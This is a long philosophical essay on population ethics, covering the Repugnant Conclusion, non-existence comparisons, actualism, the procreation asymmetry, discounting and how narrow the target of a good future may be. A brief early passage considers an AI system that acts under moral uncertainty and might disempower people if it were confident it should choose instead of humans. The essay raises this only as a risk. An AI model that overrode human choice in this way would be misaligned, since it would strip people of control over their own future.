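The other way is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking must break at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of failing add up to at least 100%. At least one condition therefore has a 25% or greater chance of failing. For a circle with n steps, this minimum is 1/n.

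The theorem still applies if we divide our probability among several rankings, because each of them breaks a condition. We are only unsure which condition to give up. Leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked also doesn't help, because Arrhenius's theorems already allow incomplete rankings.

Uncertainty may still be an honest description of our position, but the system has to act. Suppose it gives a 25% probability to each of four rankings, each of which breaks a different condition. Every step in our circle then has a 75% chance of being acceptable. If the system considered one step at a time and took each one that was probably acceptable, it would keep going round the circle. Eckersley suggests that it could ask for human supervision when no option is clearly best, though he admits that no strategy is ideal.

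Sometimes the choice won't depend on which ranking we use. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* raises the possibility that every population axiology favours the same climate policy. That would settle which climate policy to choose, but not how to compare Small and Large, which the rules rank differently.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain aims would be less likely to disempower people than systems with definite, open-ended aims. He gives no proof, and a system could be very unsure which future is best but still confident that it, rather than people, should choose.

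## Beings who might never exist

The total of 2,000 billion for Large includes the welfare of at least 990 billion people who would never live if we chose Small. Every rule for combining welfare so far counts these people. Many of us doubt that it should, because if we choose Small, they never exist and so can't miss anything.

Jan Narveson raised this doubt in a 1967 article that Knutsson would pick as the starting point of population ethics. Pummer's *How Important Is Population Ethics?* (2014) describes Narveson and others as claiming that the world gets better when people who exist anyway become happier, but not when we add happy people. Such views usually rest on the person-affecting restriction, the principle that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for at least one individual. To apply the restriction to Small and Large, we need to know whether Large is better for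 the people who would otherwise never have lived.

### Can it be better for someone to exist?

If the First World War had never happened, hardly anyone alive today would have existed, because their ancestors would have met different people or had children at different times. 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* asks whether this makes the war better for you, leaving aside its effects on the world. One objection to saying yes, even if you have a good life, is that without the war you would never have existed, so you could not have been worse off.

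Broome thinks existing can't be better for anyone than never existing. His argument has four steps:

1. Suppose it is better for Bob that he lives than that he never lived.
2. Then if he had never lived, that would have been worse for him.
3. But if he had never lived, there would have been no Bob for it to be worse for.
4. So it can't be better for Bob that he lives.

The same reasoning implies that existing can't be worse for someone, even if her whole life is agony.

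*The Value of Existence* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) rejects the second step. "Better for" relates two outcomes and a person. We can compare outcomes whether or not they ever happen, and Bob is alive, so all three are available for the comparison. If he had never lived, there would have been no Bob, and nothing would have been better or worse for him. So if living is better for Bob, then never living is worse for him, but it doesn't follow that never living would have been worse for him if he had never lived. Preferences work the same way. Bob can prefer his life to never having lived, even though he would have had no preferences if he had never lived.

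That seems a good answer to Broome's argument, but it doesn't show that the comparison makes sense. Normally an outcome is better for Bob because his welfare is higher in it, and it is hard to see what his welfare could be in an outcome without him. Melinda Roberts answers that it is zero. Her example is Nora, whose life is worse than nothing. Roberts says that in an outcome where Nora doesn't exist, she has no properties at all, which adds up to zero welfare. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that having zero welfare is itself a property, so Nora can't have it if she has no properties.

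Arrhenius and Rabinowicz propose a different test, in which a guardian angel cares only about Bob. For his sake, she would prefer a life at welfare level 50 to his never existing, and his never existing to a life at −50. She can have these preferences without assigning him a welfare level where he doesn't exist. The test is less help to someone who doubts that existence can be compared with non-existence at all, since that person may also doubt that the angel could prefer anything for Bob's sake when one of the options contains no Bob. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that the test is circular if "for his sake" just means "in view of what is better for him".

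Other philosophers defend different forms of the comparison. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, argue that the objection from missing people proves too much, because its main premise would imply that no world is better than any other for anyone. Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, goes further than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz by claiming that not coming into existence can, in an important sense, harm a person. Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, tries to explain how a miserable life could be worse for someone than never existing even though a happy life isn't better.

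If we deny that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, we can hardly keep the person-affecting restriction, which says that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. Suppose that everyone alive today will fare equally well whatever we do, and that after us will come either 10 billion people at welfare level 90 or 10 billion different people at −90. Nobody lives in both of these later populations, so on this view the first future isn't better for anyone, and the restriction implies, in this case plainly wrongly, that it isn't better.

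Even if we accept the comparison, we have to reword the restriction. Suppose we could add 10 billion people at −90 and we don't. Not adding them is better, but no one exists for whom it is better. Holtug therefore suggested that the person who benefits need only exist in one of the two outcomes. On this wider version, Large can be better than Small, because Large would be better for its extra people.

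The wider version also rules out some of the views that favour Small. If we add people at 2 to Small and change nothing else, the outcome becomes worse for nobody, but it becomes worse on the average view and on a view with a critical level of 5.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also consider the principle that an outcome is better if it would be better for everyone who would exist in either outcome. Suppose 1,000 people at welfare level 100 rise to 101, and 99,000 new people at level 1 join them. The original people gain, and if existence can be a benefit, so do the new ones. The principle then implies that the change is an improvement. This makes Dominance Addition harder to reject and supports most of the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who wants to avoid that conclusion can deny that existence ever benefits anyone, or doubt the principle.

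### Counting only some people

A simpler approach leaves the comparison alone and decides whose welfare counts. Presentists count only the people alive now. In Pummer's example, we can spend the same money either to save 100 million people from malaria or to remove a 1% chance of a bioterrorist attack that would kill all 7 billion people then alive and prevent every later generation. The expected loss from the attack is 70 million present lives, so a presentist would fight malaria. If the chance were 10%, the expected loss would be 700 million present lives, and she would agree with the total view that we should prevent the attack.

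A presentist can accept both verdicts, but she has more trouble with a tank of poison that will leak in 150 years and kill everyone in a nearby town. No one alive today will be alive then, so on her view the leak doesn't make the outcome worse, and tightening the valve to prevent it isn't worth even a minute's work. Her ranking of outcomes will also change as people are born, even if nobody learns anything new about the tank.

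Necessitarians count everyone who will exist whatever we choose, including people not yet born. They can object to the leak if the same people would live in the town either way. But large policies change who is born, because they change when and with whom people have children. In another of Pummer's cases, we can improve quality of life by 10% either for 100 million people with deworming pills or for 100 billion future people by protecting the climate. Those future people would probably not exist without the climate policy, so a necessitarian ignores them and buys the pills.

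Necessitarians also give the wrong answer about a single miserable child. Suppose a couple would slightly enjoy having a baby who would be in agony all her life. Her existence depends on their choice, so necessitarians don't count her agony and conclude that having her makes the outcome better.

Actualists count everyone who ever actually lives. The philosopher W. V. Quine held this view, which has the advantage that a miserable child counts if her parents have her. But whether she counts depends on what they do. If they decide against having her, she is never actual, so the actualist has to say they would have done nothing wrong by having her.

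*The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2025) discusses a worse case, in which we must create either a miserable person or a different person who would be even more miserable. We can put Adam's life at −10 and Eve's at −100. If we create Adam, he counts and Eve doesn't, so the actualist wishes on his behalf that we had created Eve, even though she would have been far more miserable. If we create Eve, creating Adam would have been better. Whichever person we create, we ought to have created the other.

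### Gustafsson's two choices

An actualist may reply that both options in that case are terrible, so we shouldn't expect a comfortable answer. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, found a problem that arises even when every life is worth living. In the example, you can either stop immediately, and only Alice will ever exist, or continue, and Bob will exist too and you will have to choose which of them to favour.

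| What you do | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | never exists |
| Continue and favour Bob | 2 | 5 |
| Continue and favour Alice | 4 | 1 |

If you continue, Bob is certain to exist, so he counts. Favouring him gives a total of 7 and favouring Alice gives 5, so you ought to favour him, and you know beforehand that you would.

Now suppose that you will in fact stop. Bob will then never exist, so only Alice counts. Stopping gives her 3, and continuing would give her 2, because you would go on to favour Bob. So you ought to stop. But if you had continued and favoured Alice, she would have had 4. An actualist who does what she ought to at each choice therefore ends up with a worse outcome for everyone who counts.

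The argument doesn't require adding up welfare. It is enough that 2 for Alice and 5 for Bob is better than 4 for Alice and 1 for Bob. As long as it doesn't matter who gets which amount, we can accept this because 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 1.

An actualist might say that Alice's 4 was available only in an outcome where Bob would have counted as well. Gustafsson changes the numbers to answer this:

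| What you do | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | never exists |
| Continue and create Bob | 1 | 7 |
| Continue without creating Bob | 3 | never exists |

If you continued, you would create Bob, so he would count and the total would be 8 rather than 3. As an actualist, you foresee this and stop for Alice's sake. Of two outcomes in which only Alice exists, you have then chosen the one that is worse for her, since she has 2 when she could have had 3.

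The remaining defence is to plan for the best outcome you could reach, even if you wouldn't stick to the plan. In the first case, you ought to continue, because the best plan for Alice gives her 4. But once you continue, Bob counts, and you ought to favour him. If you do what you ought to do both times, Alice gets 2, less than the 3 she would have had if you had stopped. Planning this way avoids the problem in the second case, but Gustafsson constructs a third, longer case in which it recurs.

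### Thirty years or seventy

Presentists, necessitarians and actualists all have trouble when a choice determines which people exist. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (Aaron 2023) gives a version with numbers. You can create either a child who will have thirty happy years or a different child who will have a similar first thirty years and live happily until seventy. If each year is worth 1, the lives are worth 30 and 70.

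Nearly everyone thinks it is better to create the child who will live to seventy. But if you create the other child, you don't make her worse off, because otherwise she would never have existed. She has a good life and might well be grateful.

Presentists ignore both children because neither is alive now, and necessitarians ignore both because each child's existence depends on your choice. Actualists count only whichever child you create, and creating her was the best you could do for her, so they can't criticise either choice.

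Someone who thinks existence can benefit people can explain why the longer life is better. One child would gain 70 from existing and the other only 30, and the larger gain matters more. On the total view, the longer life is also better, because it adds 70 to the total rather than 30. But both explanations imply that creating either child is better than having no child, which many people who favor the longer life don't want to accept.

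### The asymmetry

People who resist this conclusion usually still think it would be bad to create a child who would live in agony. The asymmetry is the view that the misery a person would experience is a reason not to create her, but the happiness she would experience is no reason to create her. This view covers only reasons that come from her own welfare, so there may still be others, such as her parents' wish for a child or her brother's wish for someone to play with.

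Philosophers often describe the asymmetry as common sense. The economist Dean Spears tested this in 2020 by asking people about a couple who were unsure whether to have a third child. In two studies, about 74% thought the prospect of an especially happy life was a reason to have the child and the prospect of an especially unhappy one was a reason not to. Only 12.5% in one study and 15.1% in the other gave answers that fit the asymmetry.

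Aaron (2022) argues in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* that these questions didn't isolate the child's welfare. A happy child may delight her family, and learning that she will be happy removes the worry that she might be seriously ill. People could answer only that a fact was a reason to have the child, a reason not to, or irrelevant, so someone who was merely relieved would probably have called it a reason to have her. In later studies, Spears specified the child's quality of life on a scale from 0 to 10 and asked whether that counted for or against having her. Even for the best life, no more than about 47% thought it counted in favour. The surveys give us reason to doubt that the asymmetry is obvious to everyone, but they don't show how many people would reject it if they understood it.

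Antifrustrationism implies part of the asymmetry, because satisfied wants never count in favour of a new life, but it also implies that an empty world is at least as good as any other. A less drastic explanation is that morality is about avoiding reasonable complaints. Someone you create in agony can complain, but if you don't create a happy person, nobody exists to complain. Abelard Podgorski's phrase for this is "no ghostly complaints". We could be glad when people are grateful to us without having any reason to create people who would be.

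Complaint-based theories fit the asymmetry well but give no answer in the case of the two children. The child with thirty happy years has nothing to complain about, since her life is good and she couldn't have had a better one. Several defenders admit they can't explain why the longer life is better.

### Conditional reasons

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, blames the difficulty on the assumption that welfare is something to be promoted, so that more of it is always better. He thinks our reasons to give people welfare are conditional on their existence, and compares this to promising. If you promise to help a friend move house, you have a reason to help her, but you have no reason to make promises just so you can keep them.

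On this view, we have reason to ensure that if we create a person, she has a good life. We fail if we create someone miserable. We succeed if we create someone happy, but we succeed equally well if we create nobody, just as someone who never makes a promise never breaks one.

The comparison with promises also suggests an answer to the non-identity problem. If you have to make one of two promises and can keep only one of them fully, you should make that one, even though you had no reason to promise anything in the first place. Similarly, if you are going to create a child, you should create the one whose life will go better.

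Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, think this is more plausible than earlier accounts but object that it relies on a further asymmetry that Frick doesn't explain. The worry is that he hasn't shown why creating nobody should be just as good as creating someone happy. Other things being equal, making a promise and keeping it is no better than never making it. But someone who thinks happy lives are good will say that creating a happy child is better than creating nobody, and the comparison with promises doesn't show that she is wrong.

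### Wilma's choice

Actualism might seem to imply the asymmetry without conditional reasons, because a miserable child counts once she exists and a happy child who never exists doesn't count. To test this, Campbell and Kaczmarek imagine a woman, Wilma, with a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable unless she first has a costly treatment. Having even a miserable child would meet some of Wilma's emotional needs.

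| Wilma's options | Wilma | Her child, Pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 | never exists |
| A child without treatment | 12 | −1 |
| A child after treatment | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma has no child, only her welfare counts. It would have been 12 rather than 10 if she had had an untreated child, so the actualist says she acted wrongly. If she has an untreated child, Pebbles, then Pebbles's welfare counts too. Treatment would have raised their total welfare from 11 to 12, so this choice is also wrong. Wilma can avoid acting wrongly only by having the treatment and a happy child, which leaves her own welfare at 2.

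This is far from what people who accept the asymmetry had in mind, since they think nobody has to create happy people, certainly not at such a cost to herself. The option that forces Wilma into parenthood would itself be wrong for her to take. Campbell and Kaczmarek show that several more complicated versions of actualism have the same result, and that the two new versions they tried avoid it only by sometimes allowing people to create miserable children.

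### Misfortune and unfulfilled potential

Aaron tries to keep both the asymmetry and the better verdict about the two children. On what he calls the Less Bad Theory, we have reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals but none to promote what is good for them. One bad thing is misfortune, which someone suffers when her life falls short of what a life of her kind could be. If a human life could contain 100 happy years, the child who lives for thirty falls short by 70 years, and the child who lives to seventy falls short by only 30. We therefore have a stronger reason to avoid creating the child with the shorter life. (Aaron doesn't set a single limit like 100. He gives more weight to levels of welfare that humans are more likely to reach.)

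The theory also gives a plausible answer in one of his other examples. Suppose we could create either 1,000 crabs or 1,000 humans, and either group would have exactly the same four years of mild bodily pleasure. The total welfare is equal, but it seems worse to create the humans, because their lives would fall so far short of an ordinary human life.

Judging a life by what its kind is capable of is less helpful when people can design new kinds. The beings in Designed have almost no pleasure or friendship. If their kind is capable of nothing more, they fulfil their potential and suffer no misfortune, so designers could avoid misfortune just by building less capable beings. Aaron has considered whether he must add a further standard, for what a being ought to be able to become, because of examples of possible kinds.

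A more pressing objection is that every life contains some bad things, so if these count against creating a child and the good things don't count in favour, it seems we should never have children. Aaron replies that the good things in a life can justify the bad ones without giving us a reason to create that life, just as a lamppost can stop a dog tied to it from running away without pulling it the other way. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, similarly argues that a new person's suffering can require us not to create her, while her happiness can make creating her permissible but never required.

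Knutsson thinks no such repair is necessary. He holds that positive welfare doesn't exist, that adding beings never makes things better in itself, and that a theory isn't flawed if it implies that having children is wrong. This position is consistent, but it gives up the freedom to have children or not, which most defenders of the asymmetry wanted to keep.

Aaron's answer also has a drawback. If you can have either no child or a child who would live to thirty, both options are acceptable. But if you could also have a child who would live to seventy, having the child who would live to thirty becomes worse than having none, even though neither option has changed. Aaron points out that common sense sometimes works this way. You might be free to refuse a large sacrifice that would prevent one miserable life, but if the same sacrifice could prevent two, it would be perverse to make it and prevent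 only one.

That is a reasonable defence of a theory about what we ought to do. It is less useful for ranking outcomes, because whether one history of the world is better than another shouldn't depend on what else somebody could have chosen. It is also unclear how an outcome's good parts could make it permissible without making it better.

### Is adding Bob neutral?

The natural way to turn the happy half of the asymmetry into a ranking is to say that adding a happy person is neutral, so the world becomes neither better nor worse. Broome has a short argument against this. Compare three worlds:

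| World | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 5 | never exists |
| With Bob at 1 | 5 | 1 |
| With Bob at 4 | 5 | 4 |

If neutral means equally good, then adding Bob at welfare level 1 gives a world as good as the one with Ann alone, and so does adding him at level 4. The two worlds with Bob must then be equally good. But Ann is just as well off in both and Bob is better off at level 4, so that world is better. Adding Bob therefore can't be neutral in this sense at both levels.

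Someone who accepts the asymmetry can reply that adding Bob is "neutral" in the sense that a world with him and a world without him are incomparable, like two very different careers, rather than equally good. Two worlds can both be incomparable with a third even though one is better than the other, so the fact that Bob is better off at 4 is no longer a problem. A range of critical levels gives the same answer for additions within the range.

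The problem appears when Ann's welfare changes too. Suppose Bob's arrival lowers Ann from 5 to 4, and Bob also has 4. Ann is worse off, and adding Bob is supposed to be neutral, so the result should be worse than Ann alone at 5. But Ann and Bob at 4 each is better than Ann at 5 and Bob at 1, because its total is higher and it is perfectly equal. If it were worse than Ann alone, then Ann at 5 and Bob at 1 would be worse still, and we have just said that this world is incomparable with Ann alone. So we can't say that things got worse, even though the only person who was there before lost a fifth of her welfare.

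In the same way, a gain to someone may not make the outcome better. Suppose Ann is alone at 5, and would rise to 6 if Bob were added at 1. Adding Bob wouldn't make the outcome better, though we would expect it to, since Ann gains. Ann at 5 with Bob at 3 is better than Ann at 6 with Bob at 1, because the total is 8 rather than 7 and there is less inequality. So if Ann at 6 with Bob at 1 were better than Ann alone at 5, Ann at 5 with Bob at 3 would have to be better than Ann alone too, but those two outcomes are incomparable.

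Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can stop unrelated good or bad changes from making the outcome better or worse overall. A policy that harmed everyone alive and led to some extra births might never count as making things worse. The case where Ann gains raises a further problem for anyone who thinks existence can be a benefit, because that change is better for both Ann and Bob. The principle about benefits to everyone that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz discuss then implies that the resulting world is better, so it can't be incomparable with the original.

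Incomparability also doesn't settle who should be born. In one of Pummer's examples, we start with an empty world and can add either one person with a life barely worth living or 10 billion different people with extremely good lives. If both additions are neutral, and nobody exists in both outcomes, nothing yet favours the 10 billion. We could add a rule that better lives are better even when different people live them. But the two groups also differ in size, so we would need another rule for comparing a few new people with many, which neutrality was supposed to make unnecessary.

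### Small and Large for people alive now

To apply these views to Small and Large, we have to say who lives in both. Suppose that the 10 billion people in Small include the roughly 8 billion alive now, and that all 10 billion would also live in Large.

| Who counts | Small | Large | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion alive now | 640 billion | 16 billion | Small |
| The 10 billion who live either way | 800 billion | 20 billion | Small |
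| Actual people, if Small comes about | 800 billion | 20 billion | Small |
| Actual people, if Large comes about | 800 billion | 2,000 billion | Large |

For a presentist, Small is 40 times as good as Large, because everyone alive today has 80 in Small and 2 in Large. She doesn't consider whether 2 billion or 992 billion other people will live, or how they will fare. A necessitarian agrees with her about Small. For an actualist who adds up welfare, whichever future comes about is the better one, so the view can't help anyone choose between them.

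The presentist prefers Small only because we assumed that today's people fare differently in the two futures. If both futures begin after everyone now alive has died, nothing in either counts for her, and she has to call them equally good. She then has to say the same of Designed, and of a future in which 1,000 billion people live in torment. She would rank the future of torment first if the path to it spared one person alive today a headache.

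She could avoid this by pointing out that people alive today want their descendants to flourish. But unless those wants affect how well the lives of people today go, counting them treats people today as judges of the future rather than as people affected by it. If most of them came to share Ana's love of crowded galaxies, Large would win. If they stopped caring about their descendants, she would again have no objection to the torment.

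## Very large and infinite futures

A presentist ignores everyone who will be born later. Discounting favours the present less strongly, since later welfare still counts, but counts less the further away it is. At a rate of 1% a year, welfare t years from now has a weight of 1/1.01ᵗ. Welfare a century away then counts a little over a third as much as today's, and welfare a thousand years away about 1/21,000 as much.

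Discounting can reverse the total view's ranking of Small and Large. Suppose everyone lives for a century and 10 billion people are alive at any time, so Small lasts one century and Large lasts a hundred. If we discount welfare at 1% a year, Small's total falls from 800 billion to about 509 billion, and Large's falls from 2,000 billion to about 20 billion. If everyone in Large lived during the first century instead, their discounted total would be about 1,273 billion and Large would rank first even with discounting, although their lives would be no better.

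### Does later welfare matter less?

Economists have good reasons to discount future money. Money invested today should buy more later, and an extra dollar probably does less for people who are richer than we are. These reasons don't apply to welfare, because a person's welfare already reflects how much good her money does her.

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and economist, wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is ethically indefensible. At a discount rate of 1% a year, torturing one person today counts as worse than torturing 20,000 people in a thousand years, and it is hard to see how the date alone could justify that. Peter Singer argued that when we could help a starving child in another country, physical distance makes no moral difference. A City Journal review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* points out that, by Singer's reasoning, distance in time shouldn't make a difference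 either.

Discounting also gives strange results about the past. An outcome is a whole history, so at a discount rate of 1% a year, a headache 2,000 years ago was about 440 million times as bad as the same headache today. We could avoid this by discounting in both directions from the present, but then the ranking of two histories could change just because time had passed.

One reason to discount future welfare is that later people may never exist. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years. This risk makes later welfare less likely, but that welfare would be no less valuable if it came about. An evaluator may also care less about distant generations. That is enough to make those generations' welfare count for less by the evaluator's standard, but it isn't evidence of how well their lives go.

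Arrow was more worried about how much we would have to sacrifice. Suppose that giving up one unit of welfare now would add a thousandth of a unit in every later year. Without discounting, the total gain equals the sacrifice after a thousand years and reaches a thousand units after a million, so early generations might have to give up almost everything. If we discount at 1% a year, all the later gains are worth only a tenth of a unit, so the sacrifice isn't worthwhile. Arrow's worry about what morality can demand is serious, but we could limit what people must give up without claiming that their sacrifice would make the outcome worse.

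If discounting is a mistake, it could lead to very large losses. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine an option that makes next year better but, from some later date, makes each year worse by half as much, for a million years. If the gain is 1 unit in 2101, the losses begin in 2300 and the discount rate is 2%, the discounted losses total about 0.5, so the option looks worthwhile. Without discounting, the losses total about 500,000. (Their example starts the losses in 2250, but those would total about 1.3 after discounting, so the option would not look worthwhile.) A real case might be a civilisation that uses its energy early, when waiting for the universe to cool would let it run far more computations, though physicists dispute how much it would gain by waiting.

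### Measuring a future against extinction

Even without discounting, a future can contain trillions of happy people and still be much less good than it could have been. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the shortfall with gambles, as we did with Ann's fruit. Near-term extinction gets 0, and a best feasible future, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, gets 1. Any other future gets a value of p if having it for certain is as good as a gamble with chance p of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, and a "eutopia" if its value is above 0.9.

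One test case is Common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives in our solar system. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, there is no war, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Most of us would think this is nearly as good as the future could be. But if its value is below 0.5, an even chance of a best feasible future or extinction is better than having Common-sense utopia for certain. That is hard to believe. Even if it were true, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to take the gamble, since it may be wrong to risk other people's lives.

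Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such judgements are correct on most plausible moral views. They call a view "fussy" if it implies that a mostly great future is very unlikely (under 1%, say), assuming we survive and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They call a view "easygoing" if it implies that many different futures come close to the best. Their argument depends on how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources available.

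### Linear value

On a linear view, twice the resources allow twice the value. The total view is linear at large scales, since a second galaxy could support about as many good lives as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

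Our descendants would also have to use those galaxies well. On a linear view, each region adds to the total independently of the others, so the best future repeats the most valuable arrangement of resources as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If people filled every galaxy with lives that produced a tenth as much value as that arrangement would from the same resources, the future would score 0.1.

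So a linear view is fussy if the best uses of resources are much better than other good uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill think they probably are. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they doubt he would have done it. In a survey they cite, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about the far future, because people have trouble remembering how intense an experience was, and a very intense experience isn't always a very good one. The better argument is that future beings could use resources in an enormous number of ways, and it would be surprising if many of these were almost as good as the best.

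They add that we only need to be uncertain whether some uses are vastly better, because our expectations will then include a few extreme possibilities. That shows less than they suggest. Suppose the best use is equally likely to be twice or 1,000 times as good as an ordinary one. On average it is 501 times as good, but there is still an even chance that an ordinary use achieves half of what is possible.

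### Bounded value

On a bounded view, there is some amount of value that no possible world can exceed, so we may not need the other galaxies. Let one unit be the amount of good in Common-sense utopia, and let the value of x units be

f(x) = x/(x + 1)

One unit then scores 0.5, ten units score 0.91, and no amount can score more than 1. Common-sense utopia is exactly at the threshold for being mostly great.

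But the limit could apply to the whole universe or only to what humanity adds. If it applies to the whole universe, we have to include any alien civilisations. Suppose they have already produced a million units. Our producing 20 more would then add 1.99998 times as much value as our producing 10. The view is then almost exactly linear, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. For a similar reason, averaging becomes a critical-level view when the background population is large.

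If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the aliens no longer affect the ranking. But this can lead us to choose a worse gamble for the universe. Suppose a fair coin determines whether aliens produce no units or one unit, and we can choose between two plans:

| Plan | Aliens produce 0 | Aliens produce 1 | Average value of our difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | We add 1, total 1 | We add 1, total 2 | 0.5 |
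| Uneven | We add 3, total 3 | We add 0, total 1 | 0.375 |

Under either plan, the universe has an even chance of containing only one unit. Otherwise it contains two units under the steady plan and three under the uneven one. The uneven plan is clearly better for the universe, but the view implies that the steady plan is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill count this as a major problem for views that limit only the difference we make.

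These views also have to combine good and bad things. We could subtract the bads from the goods and then apply f, or apply f to each amount separately and subtract the results. Let one unit of bads be exactly as bad as one unit of goods is good:

| Contents of the future | Subtract first | Apply f separately |
|---|---|---|
| 5 goods, no bads | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 goods, 1 bad | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 billion billion goods, 1 bad | 1.00 | 0.50 |
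| 1,000,001 goods, 1,000,000 bads | 0.50 | 0.00 |

In the third row, our descendants have settled about 10,000 billion billion stars, and all but one have excellent societies. That one star is as small a share of the total as about four millionths of a cent is of the world's present wealth. If we apply f separately, the bad star removes half of all achievable value. On this method, a future is mostly great only if it contains almost nothing bad, which makes the view fussy in a different way.

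Subtracting first avoids this result and gives an easygoing view, but it leads to what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale tipping", as the last row shows. A future with almost as much misery as happiness counts as half as good as the best, yet removing one happy star system would make it no better than extinction.

Both methods also have trouble with very bad futures. If there is a limit to how bad a world can be, adding vast amounts of suffering to a world near that limit hardly makes it worse, so a little happiness could make up for the added suffering. If there is no lower limit, a small risk of disaster can outweigh nearly certain success. With a 99% chance of a best feasible future and a 1% chance of a future with a value of −1,000, the expected value is about −9, and extinction would be better. This is an odd result for an easygoing view, which was meant to show that Common-sense utopia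 is good enough.

### When we aren't sure which view is right

Someone might divide her confidence equally between a view on which value is unbounded, a view with only an upper limit, and a view with both upper and lower limits. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the other two, for an average of 0.53. That average, which seems to make it mostly great, assumes that the step from extinction to a best feasible future matters equally on all three views. This is something like applying the zero-one rule to moral views.

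One objection to this scale is that it makes the weight of each view depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this scale would have had to reduce the unbounded view's influence on familiar choices by the same factor, which is absurd.

The choice between safety and ambition depends heavily on the method used to compare moral views. Suppose the safe option gives a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction, while the ambitious option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. One method fixes extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. It makes the ambitious option far worse than extinction, because dystopia is disastrous on the view that sets only an upper limit on value.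 Variance scaling slightly favours the safe option. A third method, which compares the views in pairs and matches them where they seem to agree, strongly favours the ambitious option. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the two more plausible methods give the unbounded view more weight in evaluating good futures, so uncertainty between the views doesn't make a mostly great future easier to reach.

### Value as a product

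Another argument that the target is narrow is that many things have to go right. Besides mistakes about welfare and population size, Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about how people will treat digital beings. If people own digital beings like software, those beings may live much worse lives than they could have. If digital beings get full voting rights, they may soon outnumber human voters and control society, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way. Space could cause similar trouble. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can claim it, a few owners might end up with nearly everything, but if the galaxies are divided equally, many might go to people who waste them.

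In one model, the value of a future is the product of its scores on several factors, each between 0 and 1. A future with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78, but the product is only 0.02 because the one very low score removes nearly all the value.

In the simplest version, the factors are independent and every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With N factors, the expected value is 1/2ᴺ. If N is 5, that is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. A future at the 99.99th percentile scores about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures score at least half that, so mostly great futures are rare in this model.

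But the result depends heavily on the five scores being independent, and they may not be. A society that thinks carefully about digital beings may also be more likely to think carefully about welfare and space. At the opposite extreme, where all five scores are always the same, the expected value rises to 0.17 and about 13% of futures are mostly great. The real figure presumably lies somewhere between these extremes, but the model doesn't determine where. It shows how a narrow target could arise, but gives little evidence that the target really is that narrow.

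Even if very few possible futures are mostly great, people might reach one by aiming for it. Forethought's *better futures* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but people build aeroplanes because they want to fly. The thesis is only about how many futures would be mostly great if nobody tried harder than people do now to bring about the best one.

### Negative futures and easier standards

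The product model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. If every factor is between 0 and 1, a galaxy full of tortured digital beings can't score below an empty one. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this alone, because two failures at −1 would multiply to make a success. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely or unimportant.

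The omission matters when we decide whether a larger future would be better. If a future has a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth −2, its expected value is −0.2. If value is linear in resources, doubling the civilisation's resources would double the expected loss. Under the model, the same expansion would be a gain, because the worst outcome is worth close to 0.

Liberals may also be easier to satisfy than the argument implies. They might consider a future excellent if everyone is free to live as she chooses and nobody is mistreated, and see no need for further galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such a society could still make a grave mistake without noticing, for instance about digital beings or about what makes a life go well. This is a good reply to someone who thinks wealth and freedom guarantee a good future, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a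 free society that avoids those mistakes has already achieved most of what matters.

Moorhouse makes a partial concession in the discussion thread, where he describes a person who doesn't care much about scale. She needs her own part of the universe to go as she wants, and needs only that the rest contain nothing she finds morally repugnant. She might also get what she wants by trade, if other people would give up little. He thinks these views may be harder to defend than they seem, but not hopeless.

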